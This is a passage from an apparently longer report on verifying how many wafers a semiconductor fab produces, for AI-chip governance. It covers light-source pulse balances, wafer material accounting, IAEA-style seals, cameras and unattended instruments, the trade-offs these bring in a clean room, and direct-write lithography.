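Light-source suppliers already have a commercial reason to count pulses. Cymer, a large supplier of deep-ultraviolet light sources that now belongs to ASML, offers service contracts priced by the number of pulses. These contracts include continuous real-time monitoring, according to Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2011. They covered 900 light sources when Laser Focus World published *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*. Cymer would lose money if a fab underreported its pulses,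 so its interests here are close to the verifier's.

Because ASML owns Cymer, the pulse count and the scanner's signed records may come from the same company. A verifier would get more independent evidence from a scanner with a light source from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor. Cymer refurbishes worn parts that customers return, and unexpectedly heavy wear might suggest a count was too low.

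*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses totals that ASML presented at a conference for the number of wafers its EUV machines had exposed in the field. A verifier would want the same figures for each machine, and would need to know whether they came from the machines or from customers.

Stage movements are almost as informative as pulses. The reticle stage sweeps once for each field, so a full lot produces 2,000 sweeps. A sensor on the outside of the machine might detect them. Older lamp-based steppers instead have a shutter that opens for each exposure.

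Wafers allow a true material balance, the basic calculation of nuclear inspectors:

unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − scrap − closing stock

A few companies make most of the world's blank wafers, so their delivery records could show how many a fab received. Scrap is harder to count because it includes broken wafers, but an inspector can weigh it. Suppose the fab scraps 5,000 wafers a month, which weigh 640 kg at about 128 grams each. If breakage and polishing make the average weight uncertain by 2%, the count could be wrong by about 100 wafers. Weighing would make a thousand hidden wafers easy to notice, but it could miss a single lot.

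Resist is less useful. If each coating takes 1 millilitre, a thousand secret wafers with 80 layers use 80 litres, compared with 8,000 for the declared wafers. Cleaning the pipes and discarding expired bottles could easily explain a difference of 1%.

A fab's total power draw is also too crude a measure, because air conditioning and idle machines use electricity even when no one is printing chips. It works better for a fab that is supposed to be closed, and Barnett and colleagues suggest electricity monitoring and satellite images for that purpose. A separate meter on each scanner's light source could distinguish printing from idling.

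*Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post about fab data, notes that some fabs test wafers electrically before shipping them. The results give another count of finished wafers. Packaging plants can also supply a count, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. These counts are most useful when the operator has no undeclared test or packaging line.

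### A balance for light-source pulses

Cymer's light sources fire between 1,000 and 6,000 times a second. To estimate how small a discrepancy a pulse count could reveal, suppose that every scanner in the fab has one of the fastest sources and that each field needs light for a twentieth of a second. Each field would then take 300 pulses, and a full lot of 2,000 fields would take 600,000.

Each of the 100 scanners makes 3,200 recorded passes a month. Scanners also fire pulses during calibration and warm-up, so the verifier allows an extra 5%. Suppose the operator has spread the 3,200 secret passes evenly, which adds 32 to each machine. One scanner's balance for the month is then, in millions of pulses:

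| | Pulses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 1,920 | 9.6 |
| Calibration and warm-up | 96 | 9.6 |
| Expected total | 2,016 | 13.6 |
| Counter reading | 2,035.2 | Negligible |
| Difference | 19.2 | 13.6 |

The first error is 9.6 if the verifier knows the number of pulses per field to within 0.5%, and the second is 9.6 if it knows the calibration allowance to within 10%. Together they give the difference a standard error of √(9.6² + 9.6²) ≈ 13.6. The difference is only 1.4 times that, so it could easily be due to chance.

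Adding up all 100 scanners helps only modestly. Each of the two errors is 16 passes per scanner. If the calibration errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their total grows only to 16 × √100 = 160 passes. But if the verifier has misjudged the pulses per field, it has probably made the same mistake for every scanner, so that error grows to 16 × 100 = 1,600 passes. The combined error is about 1,608 passes, and the 3,200 secret passes are only twice that. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about one month in 40.

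The verifier should therefore reduce the shared error first. Inspectors could watch a sample of lots and count the pulses themselves. If that reduced the uncertainty from 0.5% to 0.1%, the combined error would fall to about 360 passes, and the secret production would be unmistakable. An alarm set at three times the error would trigger at just under 1,100 passes, or 13 complete lots.

The timing of the light source's pulses could reveal a single lot, which a monthly total could not. Photonics Online (2015) reports that Cymer's SmartPulse software lets chip makers monitor the light source "with field-to-field resolution". In such data, each field should appear as a short burst, and a full lot of 25 wafers with 80 fields each should appear as 2,000 bursts over several minutes. If such a series began at 04:10 and the scanner had no pass record for that time, the verifier would have found one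 unrecorded pass. The operator might call it a calibration, but few calibrations should produce this pattern.

Gas refills are too infrequent to help much. Nikon Precision describes a light source that can fire up to 2 billion pulses between refills, enough for about 3,300 passes in this example.

### Baker's measures for fabs

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control includes an appendix on how a verifier could account for AI chips. The appendix covers three ways a country could make them in secret.

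A declared fab could underreport its production. Baker suggests measuring output with instruments on the chip-making machines or their power systems, and monitoring the fab's purchases and what leaves the site. The appendix does not specify what the instruments would detect, but a pulse counter or vibration sensor on each scanner would fit the description.

A declared fab could also contain undeclared machines. Baker adds inspections to look for them, and design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its declared plans during and after construction. The IAEA does this with simple measurements and satellite images, and sometimes with equipment that can detect changes to a room or nearby underground rooms. In a fab, inspectors would look for an unexplained space large enough for a scanner. Monitoring the perimeter could also detect machines or their parts coming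 in.

The third possibility is a secret fab. Baker suggests looking for one by using satellites, monitoring suppliers' sales, and inspecting suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex. If they are right, this is a smaller worry for now.

The perimeter monitoring has a precedent in the missile treaty discussed earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union kept teams of 30 inspectors living near three former missile assembly plants to watch the boundary. Scher and colleagues note that these inspectors could not go inside the trucks or the plants.

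Baker presents these measures as feasible, not as a policy recommendation, and judges that a combination of them could detect at least 90% of attempted violations. This judgement is based on the nuclear record, not on a test in a fab. Scher and Thiergart rate fab monitoring as highly feasible within a year, but they assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

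### Seals, cameras and unattended instruments

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections of fabs as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA uses unattended equipment to monitor sites between visits. In 2009 it had 1,133 surveillance cameras in place, checked about 28,000 seals and carried out 1,983 inspections.

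A seal is meant to show whether anyone has opened a container or interfered with a cable, so it does not have to be strong. It needs a unique identity so that nobody can replace it with another seal of the same type. Inspectors send some seals back to headquarters for examination and check others on the spot. In a fab, they could seal a scanner's service panels, a spare code reader or the manual port of a stocker.

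The IAEA sets its cameras to take pictures often enough to record anything that moves at least twice, which shows its direction. It finds cameras most effective in storage areas where little happens. They are poorly suited to a clean room where hundreds of wafer carriers move constantly, but a stocker's manual port or the back of a scanner should be quiet enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a related nuclear system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across a virtual boundary. Such a system could monitor a lithography scanner that the fab had declared out of use.

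Unattended instruments measure the process itself. Some of the IAEA's examples are close to what a fab would need. One counts spent fuel bundles as they pass a detector and records their direction, as an instrument at a wafer bridge would need to do with wafers. Another measures the temperature and flow of a research reactor's cooling water to calculate its power, then compares that with the declared level. A third monitors access ports that fuel should never go through and reports only whether any has.

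The IAEA often protects the most important routes with two devices that work differently, so that a single fault or trick cannot defeat both. For a scanner, a pulse counter and a vibration sensor would make a sensible pair.

### Trusting an instrument on the operator's site

The operator of a nuclear plant controls the building, the electricity and the people who walk past the IAEA's equipment. The IAEA therefore starts by physically protecting each instrument. A typical unattended system keeps its computer and backup power supply in a cabinet designed to reveal tampering, and seals can protect the cables that run from the sensors. The IAEA tests the whole system at its headquarters for at least 90 days before installation.

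The next task is to protect the data. The IAEA's standard digital camera authenticates and encrypts each image itself and keeps a local copy. If someone alters an image on its way to the inspectors, the authentication check should fail. The data also need reliable timestamps so that inspectors can compare them with the operator's declarations. For a pulse count, a clock error of a few minutes could make a legitimate pass look unrecorded or make a secret pass appear to match a recorded one.

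The same rules cover data about the equipment's condition. A report of a failed backup battery needs authentication, so that nobody can hide or invent the failure. It must also stay secret until a technician arrives, because an adversary who learned of it would know when best to cut the power.

Inspectors can use instruments that belong to the operator. In one plutonium plant, a network of 142 neutron detectors measures how much material is in the process area. The operator owns the detectors, but the inspectors also use the results, with extra safeguards to authenticate them. A fab would probably prefer this arrangement to a second set of sensors on every scanner.

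The IAEA also has a reason to keep some measurements from the operator. An operator who knows both the measured value and the instrument's accuracy can adjust each declaration to stay within the expected error and divert a little material each time. The same applies to the pulse balance, where an operator who knew the alarm was set at 1,100 passes could stay below it. The operator will have its own pulse counts, so the verifier would have to keep its alarm level and error estimates secret instead.

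### Where a fab differs from a nuclear plant

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so a detector can identify them through the wall of a container. A wafer from a secret lot emits no comparable signal and looks like any other wafer. Instruments in a fab can therefore count exposures and wafers, but they cannot distinguish a permitted chip from a forbidden one unless they examine the pattern.

Wafers are also much easier to carry than missiles. A lot of 25 wafers weighs about 3.2 kg without its carrier. Guards at a fab's gate would have to check small packages as well as trucks, and examine wafers even when their carriers were sealed against dust.

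The risk of contamination limits what inspectors can install. A cabinet with a fan, or a seal that someone has to cut, could release particles near the wafers. The verifier should put its equipment outside the clean areas where possible. The large laser that powers an EUV source usually stands on the floor below the clean room, so a pulse counter there would be less likely to contaminate the wafers.

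Baker assumes that an average nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month, each worth $15,000, would lose about $100 million in two days. Operators would refuse any instrument whose failure could stop a scanner. But if the scanner keeps running after an instrument fails, the verifier has a gap in its data, which is another reason to put two independent instruments on each scanner. A fab with 100 scanners would then need 200 instruments, and six such fabs would need more instruments than the IAEA had cameras in 2009.

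Trade secrets may cause the most arguments. Nuclear plants have them too, and the IAEA encrypts the data it transmits and treats it as confidential. But a time-stamped pulse log would show a fab's output almost minute by minute and how much light it gives each layer, both of which competitors would find valuable. A sealed computer on the site could compare the pulses with the committed records and send out only the times that did not match. Inspectors would then need to examine the raw data only for those few minutes.

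### Lithography without a reticle

Direct-write lithography draws a pattern straight onto the wafer, usually with an electron beam, much as a mask writer draws one on a reticle. It uses no reticle, so even complete and accurate reticle records cannot cover it.

Direct writing is far slower than projecting an image, so it is impractical for printing all 80 layers of a thousand wafers, but using it for a few layers is more plausible. If a secret variant differed from a permitted chip only in some of its wiring, the fab could print the common layers with registered masks and write the others directly. The verifier would therefore need a declaration of every direct-write machine, a count of the wafers each one processed, and a registered pattern file for each job. It would also have to examine some of those wafers under a microscope and compare them with the files, because there would be no mask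 to inspect.
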